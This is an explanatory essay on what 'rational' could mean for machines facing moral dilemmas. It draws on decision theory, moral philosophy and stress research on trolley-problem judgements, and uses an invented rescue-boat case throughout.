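# Can machines decide rationally in moral dilemmas, and what would "rational" mean there?

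## The question and the terms it needs

A moral dilemma is, roughly, a situation in which a person has a duty to do each of two things but can do only one. Some of the difficulty seems to come from the limits of human minds, since people panic or cannot foresee what will happen. Computers calculate quickly and do not panic, which raises the question of whether a machine could decide such cases more rationally than people do. The answer depends equally on what made the choice difficult and on what "rational" means. It can mean finding effective means to a given end, or responding correctly to the reasons for and against the end itself.

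Jean-Paul Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946) describes one of the most cited cases. During the German occupation of France, a pupil asked Sartre for advice. He wanted to leave for England and join the Free French Forces to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But his father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans, and his mother lived alone with the pupil, who was her only remaining consolation. Anything he did for her was sure to help her, while his attempt to join the fighting might come to nothing, since he could get stuck in a camp in Spain on the way, or reach England or Algiers and spend the war filling in forms.

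Suppose the student had owned a very good forecasting machine. It could have estimated his odds of getting through Spain and of seeing combat, how much difference one more soldier would make, and how his mother would fare without him. Philosophers disagree about whether this would have settled the matter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains. Some think the whole difficulty is uncertainty about the consequences: if the student could be sure of making a difference against the Germans, the duty to fight would prevail, and if he would make almost none, the duty to his mother would. Others think the two duties are equally weighty, in which case even a perfect forecast would not tell him which to choose.

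Sartre did not think any general rule could settle the student's dilemma. Christian charity requires loving one's neighbour, but the mother and the fellow patriot are both neighbours. Kant's ethics forbids treating people as mere means, but the student risks treating the soldiers who fight on his behalf that way if he stays, and his mother if he goes. The student then tried to decide by the strength of his feelings, but Sartre objected that he could only find out whether he loved his mother enough to stay by actually staying. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

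### What counts as a moral dilemma

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) points out in *Moral Dilemmas* that people commonly call any difficult moral problem a moral dilemma, and sometimes use the term for problems where it is unclear whether morality is involved at all. Psychologists use it nearly as broadly. In their experiments, a moral dilemma is usually any story in which a gain in one moral value means a loss in another. Philosophers use a stricter definition, in which a moral dilemma is a situation where morality requires an agent to do each of two things, the agent can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other.

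The last condition excludes many cases, including one from Plato's *Republic*. Socrates asks Cephalus about a man who borrows weapons from a friend. The friend later goes mad and demands them back. Cephalus agrees that the man must not return them. The man's duty to return what he borrowed conflicts with his duty to protect people from harm, but this is not a moral dilemma, because protecting people plainly overrides returning the weapons. He can also return them later, once his friend is no longer dangerous.

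A duty can persist even when another duty overrides it. Sinnott-Armstrong compares moral requirements to physical forces, which still pull on an object when a stronger force overcomes them. For example, someone who breaks a promise for an excellent reason may still owe an apology.

In a moral dilemma in the strict sense, both sides of the conflict must also be requirements, not merely reasons. By Sinnott-Armstrong's test, a reason is a requirement if it would be wrong to ignore it without an adequate justification or excuse. A woman may be able to help only one of two equally needy people. If she helps enough others at other times, she may do no wrong by passing either of them by, and then she is not in a strict moral dilemma. But a man who can keep only one of two promises he has made faces conflicting requirements, assuming that morality requires him to keep his promises.

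The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that duties have no fixed order of priority, though one would be convenient, especially for programmers. Preventing harm outweighs keeping a promise in the case of the mad friend, but a very important promise can outweigh preventing a mild harm. If Ross is right, nobody can tell which duty prevails without looking at how much of each is at stake in the case at hand.

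The Stanford Encyclopedia entry separates epistemic conflicts, where the agent does not know which duty takes precedence, from ontological ones, where neither duty overrides the other. Only ontological conflicts are moral dilemmas in the strict sense, and philosophers disagree about whether any exist. The two kinds may well feel the same to the person deciding. Failing to find an answer does not show that there is none, because the agent may lack facts, be unable to foresee the consequences, or be unsure which principles apply.

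This distinction affects what we can expect of a machine. If one duty prevails but the agent cannot tell which, better evidence or faster computation may help to identify it. If neither prevails, a machine that reports that one does is wrong, however good its forecasts were.

### Four sources of difficulty

Most real decisions are difficult for several reasons at once, and it helps to separate those reasons because a method that addresses one may not help with another.

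One source of difficulty is stress. Fear, exhaustion or a deadline can make people choose badly even when a right answer exists and they have all the facts. Sartre would have resisted treating every painful feeling as an impairment, since he took the anguish of a military leader who sends men to their deaths to be a condition of acting at all. Another source is ignorance of results. The student did not know whether he would ever get out of Spain, and the forecasting machine is most obviously useful for questions like this.

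Some values also lack a common scale. No unit measures both a mother's despair and a small contribution to the liberation of France, so even someone who knew every consequence might not know how to compare them. This can make a choice hard without making it a moral dilemma, as when someone chooses between two careers.

Finally, there may be no innocent option. Even if the student is calm, knows exactly what will follow from each choice, and has somehow compared the values at stake, he may still wrong his mother by going and his country by staying. If so, no further information or calculation will give him an innocent option.

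### Three kinds of machine

"Machine" covers systems that get their standard of a good choice in different ways. The simplest to describe is a planner with a written objective function, which is a formula that gives each outcome or plan a number. The planner then makes that number as large as possible, or as small as possible if lower is better.

Planners of this kind already help to save lives. The US Coast Guard put its first computerised search-planning system into operation in 1974 and began developing a new one, SAROPS, in 2003, according to Kratzke, Stone and Frost in *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System*. *An Overboard Long Island Lobsterman*, an account by Metron, which developed SAROPS, describes how the software maps where a missing person probably is, allowing for winds, currents and failed searches, and then recommends the search pattern with the highest probability of detection.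 That probability is the objective function in the last step, so the software ranks one pattern above another if it makes finding the person more likely.

Many problems involve more than one aim. The section *Optimization* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023) describes exam scheduling at the University of British Columbia, which in one term had to fit 1,700 course sections and 30,000 students into 52 time slots and 274 rooms. Some of the university's demands were constraints, which are rules that exclude a plan no matter what it would achieve. For example, no room could hold more students than its capacity. Violating the other demands added penalties, such as a set amount for each student with back-to-back exams and another for each student with two exams on one day. The objective function was the total penalty, and the computer looked for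 the timetable that made it smallest.

The costs were not all equal, and this is where weights come in. A weight is the number that fixes how much one value counts against another in an objective function. Say that each clash (a student with two exams at the same time) costs 10 points and each back-to-back pair costs 1. These figures are made up, as are the following two timetables:

| | Clashes | Back-to-back pairs | Total cost if a clash costs 10 | Total cost if a clash costs 20 |
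|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable A | 40 | 500 | 900 | 1,300 |
| Timetable B | 60 | 200 | 800 | 1,400 |

If each clash counts for 10 points, the computer picks timetable B, and if it counts for 20, the computer picks A. The students and rooms are the same and the arithmetic is correct both times, so the person who set the weight determined the result, perhaps without realising it. Sartre noticed something similar about human advisers. If his student had chosen to consult a priest in the Resistance, or one who collaborated, he would already have decided what kind of advice to expect. Someone who consults a planner and knows its weights is in much the same position.

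In the exam example, no timetable was possible under the constraint that no student may have two exams at the same time. The university therefore allowed up to 30 clashes per section and attached a penalty to each one. More generally, a constraint can be replaced with a penalty so large that no combination of other penalties could outweigh it. The computer will then find a plan that breaks as few rules as possible, even when no plan satisfies them all. This is often sensible engineering, but it also turns an absolute prohibition into a very large penalty, and someone who believes that certain acts are wrong whatever the benefits may not accept that the two are the same.

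When results are uncertain, the planner also needs probabilities. The standard approach is to calculate a plan's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. *Planning with Uncertainty*, from an earlier edition of the same textbook, uses the word "utility" for a measure of preference that combines with probability in this way. If the value of an outcome is the number of people saved, a plan with a 50% chance of saving four people and a 50% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of two lives, the same as a plan that is certain to save two. An objective function that counts only the expected number of lives saved ranks the two plans equally, so anyone who thinks certainty is worth something extra needs a different objective function.

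A second kind of machine learns its values from data, so nobody writes its finished objective function in advance. Earlier editions of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defined the goal of AI as building systems that try to maximise expected utility, with human designers supplying the objective. The fourth edition no longer assumes that the objective is fixed and known to the system, which may have to learn what to maximise and to work acceptably while it is still uncertain. A rescue service could, for example, let such a system infer from records of past decisions how much weight coordinators had given to speed, numbers and promises. If the coordinators had been inconsistent, the system ought to end up uncertain about the weights, and a good design would make it take that uncertainty into account when acting.

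The third kind of system is a language model, such as those behind chatbots, which is trained on text to produce text. Training does involve an objective function, because it adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve a score. *Optimization* mentions that some large models have more than a trillion parameters. But that score is not a formula about boats or mothers. When someone describes a dilemma to a chatbot, it produces an answer, and usually some reasons, without a hand-written objective function for the dilemma, so there is no list of weights to inspect. The three kinds can also be combined. For example, a language model can pass a routing problem to a conventional planner and then explain the result in words.

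### An invented rescue case

The following case, including its numbers, is invented, and this report will return to it. A rescue coordinator has one boat, which can reach only one of two groups before dark. North has two people, and a rescue attempt there has a 90% chance of success. South has five people, and an attempt there has a 40% chance. An attempt saves either everyone in the group or no one. The coordinator has promised North that the boat will come.

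| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 90% | 40% |
| Expected lives saved | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 |
| Chance that the attempt saves nobody | 10% | 60% |
| Promise that the boat will come | Yes | No |

The boat will come back from North with two people or none, and from South with five or none. Over many identical attempts, the average number rescued would approach the expected value, which is 1.8 for North and 2.0 for South. South is therefore higher by 0.2 lives, but neither figure accounts for the promise.

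## Four things "rational" can mean

The coordinator's two options differ by 0.2 expected lives and in whether a promise is kept. Someone who calls one of them "the rational choice" could mean that it fits with her other preferences, that it is the best way to get what she wants, that she reached it by a sensible procedure in the time she had, or that it is what she has most reason to do. A machine can meet some of these standards much more easily than others, so people who disagree about whether machines are rational may just be applying different standards.

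### Consistency

The least demanding standard ignores what people want and asks only whether their preferences fit together. Its best-known statement comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 considered preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities, so sending the boat to either group is a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four axioms for such preferences:

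- **Completeness:** of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A.
- **Continuity:** if she ranks B between A and C, then there is some lottery between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if she finds B at least as good as A, this does not change when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

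Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function *u* gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Her preferences only have to match this ranking; she doesn't have to calculate it.

We can find the utilities by asking about lotteries. Leaving the promise aside for now, we give saving nobody a utility of 0 and saving all five people in South a utility of 1. We then ask the coordinator what chance of saving five (and otherwise nobody) would be as good as saving two for certain. If she answers 40%, saving two has a utility of 0.4. North then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and South has 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so she should choose South. If she answers 50%, North's expected utility rises to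 0.45 and she should choose North. Both answers are compatible with every axiom, so she can't decide where to send the boat by consistency alone.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the ranking unchanged. This means that one person's utilities do not share a scale with anyone else's. A machine that adds up the utilities of everyone affected therefore relies on a further assumption about how to compare utilities between people, which the theorem does not supply.

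The usual argument for obeying the transitivity axiom is the money pump, a series of trades that drains money from someone whose preferences run in a circle. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a dean in 1955 who has three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate has an offer of A. He prefers C to A because it pays a lot more, B to C because it is more prestigious for only a little less money, and A to B for the same reason. So he pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. He ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

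A candidate who knew what was coming could avoid this. He would see that if he accepted B, he would end up paying to get A back. He prefers C to that, so he would stop at C. But Gustafsson shows that a different sequence of offers can still extract money from people who think ahead. Suppose the dean asks for $20 at the start to leave contract A in place and end the meeting. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer him B, and if he refuses that, C. The candidate knows that he would accept C at the last step, since he prefers it to A. He prefers B to C, so he would accept B when it was offered. Refusing to pay would therefore get him B, and he would rather have A, even at a cost of $20. So he pays, although he could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

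A machine can pass this test easily. If a planner ranks plans by giving each a single number, its preferences cannot be circular. *Preferences and Utility*, a section of an AI textbook, even defines an agent as rational if it obeys six axioms much like those above, and leaves readers to judge whether this matches their intuitive notion of rationality.

### Why the axioms are disputed

There are well-known cases where people break the axioms without seeming irrational. The French economist Maurice Allais described one in the 1950s. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

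| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, since it makes them certain of $2,400. They also prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4, since they may well get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. But lotteries 1 and 2 pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, and so do lotteries 3 and 4. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. In utilities, preferring lottery 2 to lottery 1 means that

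0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0),

and preferring lottery 3 to lottery 4 means exactly the reverse. No assignment of utilities to the prizes can produce both preferences, so these people violate independence.

One can try to rescue these preferences by redescribing the outcomes. Perhaps getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed $2,400 is worse than just getting nothing, because of the regret. That makes the preferences consistent, but if we may always redescribe outcomes like this, no choice is inconsistent. Gustafsson therefore proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This seems sensible, but it relies on a view about which differences it is rational to care about, and the axioms do not include one.

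Continuity is awkward for anyone who believes in absolute prohibitions, because it implies that any terrible outcome is worth risking for a modest gain if the risk is small enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the many people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny risk of death. This is a good reply to people who think they would never trade safety for money. It is less clear that it works against someone who thinks that no chance of a slightly better result could justify, say, deliberately drowning one of the people in North. Gustafsson admits that he can find only something close to a money-pump argument for continuity.

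Completeness may be the most doubtful of the four, because people often have no settled preference between very different things. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim that such gaps leave someone open to exploitation. Suppose a woman has no preference between a trip to the mountains and a trip to the sea, even if the mountain trip costs $20 more. She swaps her mountain trip for the sea trip, then pays $20 to swap back. Her preferences seem to allow both trades, but together they leave her $20 poorer. She can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down.

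Gustafsson would object to this rule. He assumes that only the options still open should matter to a choice, so what she gave up earlier should be irrelevant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the rule's success is a reason to doubt that assumption. I don't think the money pump itself is a decisive argument for the assumption, since the rule prevents the loss.

Even if the axioms withstand these objections, satisfying them is a small achievement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that almost any behaviour fits some utility function, even never doing anything. So a consistent machine might still be useless, or send the boat to the wrong place every time.

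### Instrumental rationality

Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to one's ends. Suppose the coordinator wants only to save as many people as she can, but always prefers to send the boat to the nearest group, whatever the odds. Her preferences between plans may be consistent, but she is not instrumentally rational, because following them is a poor way to get what she wants.

This idea is most associated with David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that reason discovers facts, including facts about what causes what, but that facts move us to act only when we already want something. He called reason "the slave of the passions". He thought a desire could be called unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, either that the thing desired exists or about how to get it, and that even then the fault lies in the belief. Someone who wants to send the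 boat South because he believes there are fifty people there will lose that desire when he learns there are five. But if he knows all the facts and does not care about any of them, his indifference is not contrary to reason on Hume's view. Hume said the same of preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on decision-making in organisations, took a similar view. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he called reason "wholly instrumental" (quoted in Boris Smus's notes on the book). On this view, reason can help us reach our goals but cannot select the final ones. We can still use reason to criticise a goal that is a means to something else. If the coordinator wants a faster boat only to save more people, evidence that a second radio would save more gives her a reason to change her mind about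 the boat.

Machines have their clearest advantage in instrumental rationality. Given an objective function, good probabilities and a problem small enough to compute, a planner can find the best means far more reliably than a person can. In the rescue case, though, it first needs to be given an end. It should send the boat South if the end is to save the most people on average, and North if the end is to maximize the chance that somebody survives, or to keep the promise. Each choice is instrumentally rational for its end, and more computing power would not help the coordinator choose between the ends.

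### Bounded rationality

The standards so far ignore the time a decision takes. When Simon wrote his first book, *Administrative Behavior*, a common idea in economics was that a fully rational choice considers every alternative and every consequence. *Herbert Simon*, a biographical chapter on him, describes how he dismissed this as absurd for human beings, who have limited time and information and whose place in an organisation limits what they see. He called rationality within such limits "bounded rationality".

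Simon's best-known example of it is satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". Someone who satisfices decides what would be good enough, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that meets the standard. Suppose the coordinator will accept any plan with at least an even chance of saving someone. She considers South first and rejects it because its chance is only 40%, then considers North and sends the boat there. But if her standard is an expected 1.5 lives, both plans pass, and she will choose whichever she looks at first. Satisficing is quick partly because it ignores differences between options that meet the standard.

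What counts here is whether the procedure was a good one, not whether it found the best option. Sometimes a good procedure includes gathering more information. Imagine that a radio call would tell the coordinator for certain whether an attempt at South would succeed. If the call took no time, she would send the boat South when the answer was yes and North when it was no. Ignoring the promise, and assuming that the two attempts do not affect each other's chances, this would save

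0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1.8 = 3.08

people on average, compared with 2.0 if she sent the boat South without calling. But suppose the call takes so long that there is only a 60% chance of enough daylight for any rescue afterwards. The average then falls to about 1.85, and she would do better to send the boat at once. A person with minutes to spare may not be able to do even this calculation, since working out whether to keep thinking also takes time.

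Some human shortcuts look more reasonable by the standard of bounded rationality than when compared with an ideal calculator. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe research on "resource rationality", which explains many apparent biases as sensible uses of limited mental resources. Habits, for example, spare people laborious planning when time is short. Some decisions are still mistakes because they use limited time badly, as when a coordinator spends an hour comparing fuel prices while people drown.

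Machines are bounded too, because some problems are too large for any computer to solve exactly. A fast planner can compare far more routes before dark than a person can, but it must eventually stop and act on the best plan it has found. It can do this well, and so pass the test, but someone still has to decide what the plan should achieve and what counts as good enough.

### Substantive rationality

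Substantive rationality means responding correctly to the reasons there are, so unlike the previous three standards, it gives us grounds to call an end itself irrational. Chang's *Three Dogmas of Normativity* (2022) distinguishes it from structural rationality, which concerns the rules by which one state of mind should lead to another. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a person meets a snake in the grass and has a reason to stay perfectly still. On the common view, people discover reasons like this one rather than invent them, but Chang thinks people can create some of their own reasons.

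Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he doesn't care at all about those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one next Wednesday. He has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the agony will hurt just as much as on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he will mind it terribly. Parfit thought this pattern of concern was plainly irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it.

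Inconsistency does not seem to fully explain what is wrong with him. His preferences do change in a way that could cost him money. On Monday he would pay a little to move the operation to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay a lot to move it back. But that problem disappears if he makes one irrevocable choice on Monday. His preferences that day may satisfy all four axioms, and he still seems to be making a mistake. The philosopher Sharon Street disagreed in a 2009 paper. She argued that once we imagine such a person in enough detail, with a whole outlook in which his indifference makes sense, he starts to look alien instead of mistaken.

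A programmer could give a planner the same pattern by setting the weight of deaths on Tuesdays to zero. The planner would then assign no value to launching a boat on a Tuesday. It would still be consistent and pursue its objective efficiently, so it could not find the error by checking its arithmetic.

Immanuel Kant agreed that anyone who wills an end must, if rational, also will the necessary means to it, but he argued that some requirements of reason hold whatever a person wants. The best known is to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow. Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he cannot. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and the trick would no longer work. The coordinator made her promise honestly, but a Kantian might still ask whether she could will that every coordinator break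 a promise for an extra 0.2 expected lives. People waiting for rescue could then rely on very little. But the answer depends on how one words the principle. A rule that allows breaking promises only when more lives are at stake may pass the test, and it is not obvious which wording describes what she is doing.

The sociologist Max Weber drew a contrast that sounds like the one between instrumental and substantive rationality but differs from it. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he called an action instrumentally rational if the person weighs ends, means and side effects against one another. He called it value-rational if the person acts from a conscious belief that a kind of conduct is right in itself, whether or not it succeeds. A coordinator who sends the boat North because they believe keeping a promise is right in itself acts value-rationally, and so does a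 fanatic who dies for a terrible cause. Weber was classifying the ways people act and did not claim that their values were correct.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use Weber's terms to criticize expected utility theory. They argue that it covers only instrumental rationality, which makes it a poor foundation for AI systems that are supposed to act on human values. People may prefer one plan to another because it is kinder or more honest, for instance, but a utility function records the preference without the reason for it. The theory therefore gives no guidance on why human and animal lives matter, or when a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency. The researchers propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards. They also think that formal methods for reasoning about arguments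 and duties could help machines examine preferences instead of just satisfying them, though they admit that much of this work remains to be done.

### Can a rational agent have monstrous ends?

A coordinator who wants as many people as possible to drown would have the original coordinator's utilities with the signs reversed. Leaving the boat in the harbour now scores 0, North scores −1.8 and South −2.0, so she leaves it there. Reversing a consistent set of preferences always gives another consistent set, so she satisfies the axioms if the original coordinator did. She also chooses effective means to her end. If she is rational, rationality seems to be worth much less than people suppose.

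*An Exercise for Sharpening One's Thinking* (IWP Books, 2022) reproduces Simon's suggestion to read Hitler's *Mein Kampf* analytically, as if preparing for a debate. Most readers would reject many of the book's factual claims, especially those about Jews and Marxists. So part of what is wrong with the book is false belief, which even Hume would let reason correct. But correcting the facts does not seem to be enough, because someone could get every fact right and still give no weight to the lives of people outside his own group.

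A Humean can accept all this and deny that it is a problem. The murderous coordinator is cruel, and we have every reason to stop her, but cruelty is a moral fault, not a failure of reasoning. Calling her irrational suggests that a good enough argument would change her mind, when it might only make her more effective. This reply fits the fact that some very intelligent people are wicked. It is less convincing for Parfit's man, whose indifference to Tuesdays harms only himself. His indifference is hard to call a moral fault, yet something seems to have gone wrong. The Humean has to say, as Street does, that he is merely very unusual.

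Kantians think the cruel coordinator does make a mistake in reasoning. Christine Korsgaard gave the most developed modern version of this argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). People can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons. They get those reasons from how they see themselves, for example as a parent, a doctor or a citizen. One can also ask why any of these roles should matter, and Korsgaard answers that we need some such role because we are beings who have to act for reasons. Anyone who takes her own reasons seriously therefore already values her capacity to act for reasons, which Korsgaard calls her humanity. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are essentially shareable, so a person cannot consistently value humanity in herself and treat it as worthless in others. If that is right, simply being an agent commits a person to some ends, and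 the coordinator's project conflicts with a commitment she cannot give up.

Critics most often resist the last step. The coordinator may agree that her own capacity to act for reasons matters to her, but ask why anyone else's should. The philosopher David Enoch raised a further objection. He imagined someone content to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the commitments that supposedly come with agency. If she does not care whether she counts as an agent, it is unclear why those commitments should bind her.

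Korsgaard's argument would offer limited reassurance about machines even if it worked. It applies to beings that can question their own desires and need reasons to act on them. A planner that ranks routes by a fixed formula does nothing of the kind, so it could pursue a monstrous objective without contradicting any commitment of its own. The Humean and the Kantian disagree about whether to call the cruel coordinator irrational, but neither thinks that consistency and efficiency would make her ends acceptable. For the original coordinator, the four senses come apart as follows:

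| Sense of "rational" | The test | Can a machine pass? | The rescue case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do the preferences fit together? | Yes, if it ranks all plans by a single number | Either North or South can be consistent |
| Instrumental | Does the choice serve the given ends? | Often, with good forecasts and a problem it can compute | South for the most expected lives; North for the best chance of saving someone, or to keep the promise |
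| Bounded | Was the procedure good, given limited time and information? | Yes, and speed helps, but someone must set the standard | Either choice can pass; a radio call is worth making only if enough daylight would remain |
| Substantive | Does the choice respond correctly to the reasons there are? | Disputed; a planner with a fixed objective cannot question it | Depends on how much the promise and the extra 0.2 expected lives really matter |

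## What stress does to human judgement in dilemmas

A frightened or exhausted coordinator could fall short of any of the four senses of "rational", although none of them refers to the decider's state of mind. She might misremember the odds or forget that a second boat is available. Stress might also make her care more or less about her promise to North, and it is harder to tell whether that would be a mistake. Psychologists have mostly studied this last kind of change, using stories in which someone can save several people by killing one.

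### The dual-process model

In the best-known sacrificial dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, you can stop it only by pushing someone off a bridge into its path. Either action kills one person and saves five, but most people judge them differently. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, gave both cases to students with no time limit, and 80% approved of diverting the trolley while 15% approved of pushing the person.

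Psychologists call an answer utilitarian if it favours the better outcome, here sacrificing one person to save five, and deontological if it follows a moral rule, such as not killing. Giving either answer does not show that a person holds the corresponding theory. Someone may refuse to push a person in front of a trolley, for example, because they doubt that a human body would stop it.

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, explains the difference between the two cases with a dual-process model. One process is fast and emotional, while the other is slow and deliberate and compares costs with benefits. The thought of pushing a person to his death sets off something like an emotional alarm, especially when the agent intends the harm and uses his own muscles to inflict it. The two processes depend on different regions at the front of the brain, and a third region detects conflict between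 them. If the slow process then prevails, the answer is utilitarian. In the switch case the alarm is weak, so most people choose to save more lives. The model also fits the finding that patients with damage to the emotional region give more utilitarian answers.

If Greene is right, anything that hinders the slow process should make utilitarian answers rarer, at least when the alarm is strong. Cummins and Cummins tested this with 189 students and 20 dilemmas. Some students could take as long as they wanted, while the others had an average of 4.4 seconds after reading before the screen told them to respond immediately. The hurried students gave fewer utilitarian answers. To check whether people in a hurry just say no to everything, they ran a second experiment in which they asked some students whether it was appropriate to act and others whether it was appropriate to refuse. Hurry reduced utilitarian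 answers with either question.

Other results from the same experiments fit the model badly. In one story, the agent throws an injured person out of an overcrowded lifeboat to save the rest. This is deliberate harm by muscle power, as in the footbridge case, but 67% of the students approved of it. Participants also answered faster when a dilemma had more of these alarming features, although a conflict between the two processes should have slowed them down. In a third experiment, students rated pleasant photographs before deciding. This should have weakened their emotional reaction and led to fewer deontological answers, but they gave more. Emotion probably does influence quick judgements, but Greene's list of alarming features does not reliably predict which stories will trigger it.

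It is uncertain even whether time pressure affects moral judgements. *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations* (Li, Gao and Zhang, 2022) mentions a study of 1,413 people, far larger than most in this field, in which neither it nor a distracting task had an effect.

### Putting people under stress

The standard way to make people anxious in a laboratory is the Trier Social Stress Test, which Clemens Kirschbaum and two colleagues introduced in 1993. The participant faces a panel and a running camera, and learns that he must give a speech as if applying for a job. After about ten minutes of preparation, he speaks for five minutes without notes, while the panel watches with blank faces and tells him to continue if he stops early. He then spends five minutes counting down aloud from 1,022 in steps of 13, starting again whenever he makes a mistake. Researchers measure the stress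 hormone cortisol in his saliva before and after the test. A control group does a less unpleasant task.

Youssef, Dookeeram and colleagues (2012), in *Stress alters personal moral decision making*, gave people either this test or a control task, followed by 30 stories. Some stories raised no moral question, while others were impersonal dilemmas like the switch case or personal dilemmas like the footbridge case. The stressed group gave fewer utilitarian answers, but only to the personal dilemmas, and people whose cortisol responded more strongly gave fewer such answers. The usual explanation, given in In-Mind's *How stress influences our morality*, is that stress keeps people from thinking the situation over, so they go with their gut reaction.

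The arithmetic in the Trier test is tiring as well as stressful, and mental tiredness alone might change people's answers. Starcke, Ludwig and Brand (2012), in *Anticipatory stress interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, used the threat of a speech instead. They told half of their 50 students that after the experiment they would have to evaluate their own cognitive abilities in front of two psychologists, who would question them about any discrepancy with their test results. The other students thought about their last holiday. Both groups then spent eight minutes on a logic test, which the researchers described to the stressed group as an intelligence test and to the others as a filler task. Nobody gave a speech, but the stressed group's average heart rate rose from 77 to 95 beats per minute.

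The stressed students gave utilitarian answers 42% of the time and the others 50%. The gap was 0.58 standard deviations for personal dilemmas and 0.40 for impersonal ones. (On this measure, Cohen's *d*, 0.5 usually counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one.) The stressed students also took longer to answer, averaging 7.1 seconds compared with 5.3. If stress makes people skip slow thinking, as the usual explanation holds, they should have answered faster. Youssef and colleagues had found no difference in speed.

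Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with 53 Chinese students, without the logic test. Out of six dilemmas, the stressed students gave an average of 2.88 utilitarian answers and the others 4.15, a large effect (*d* = 0.89). The stressed students also found the stories more unpleasant to read, and this statistically accounted for their more deontological answers. The researchers concluded that stress strengthens people's deontological inclinations and does not affect their utilitarian ones. Their evidence that utilitarian inclinations are unaffected is thin. On separate measures of the two, the stressed group scored 0.62 standard deviations higher on deontological inclinations and 0.49 lower on utilitarian ones. The utilitarian difference fell just short of statistical significance, but a sample of 53 can easily miss a real effect of that size.

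Overall, short-term stress seems to make utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas somewhat less common, though the experiments are small and nearly all the participants were students.

### Respect for a rule or reluctance to act

In the usual sacrificial dilemma, the deontological answer is also to do nothing. Someone who doesn't push because killing is wrong therefore gives the same answer as someone who freezes. In 2017, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues published a method for telling the two apart, called the CNI model after consequences, norms and inaction.

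The method uses four versions of each dilemma. A moral norm forbids the action in two of them and requires it in the other two. Within each pair, the benefits of acting are greater than the costs in one version and smaller in the other. For example, suppose a climber is hanging from a rope. In two versions, you decide whether to cut the rope, either to save five other people or to spare five people a cold night on the mountain. In the other two, you decide whether to stop someone else who is about to cut it for one of those reasons. Someone who cares only about the norm against killing will never cut the rope and will always stop the other person, while someone who only wants to avoid acting will do neither.

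The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps, like the branches of a tree:

1. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences, which means acting if the benefits exceed the costs and otherwise not.
2. Failing that, with probability N, the answer follows the norm.
3. Failing that too, the answer is inaction with probability I, and otherwise action.

Suppose C and N are both 0.2 and I is 0.5 (these numbers are invented). When the question is whether to cut the rope to save five lives, 20% of the answers are based on consequences, and these are all "yes". A fifth of the remaining 80% are based on the norm, so 16% of all answers are "no" for that reason. The other 64% split evenly between action and inaction, so the total for "yes" is 20% + 32% = 52%.

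Now imagine two ways in which stress could change these people. It could double their respect for norms, so that N rises to 0.4, or it could make them more reluctant to act, so that I rises to 0.625. The percentages in the table are the "yes" answers that the model predicts:

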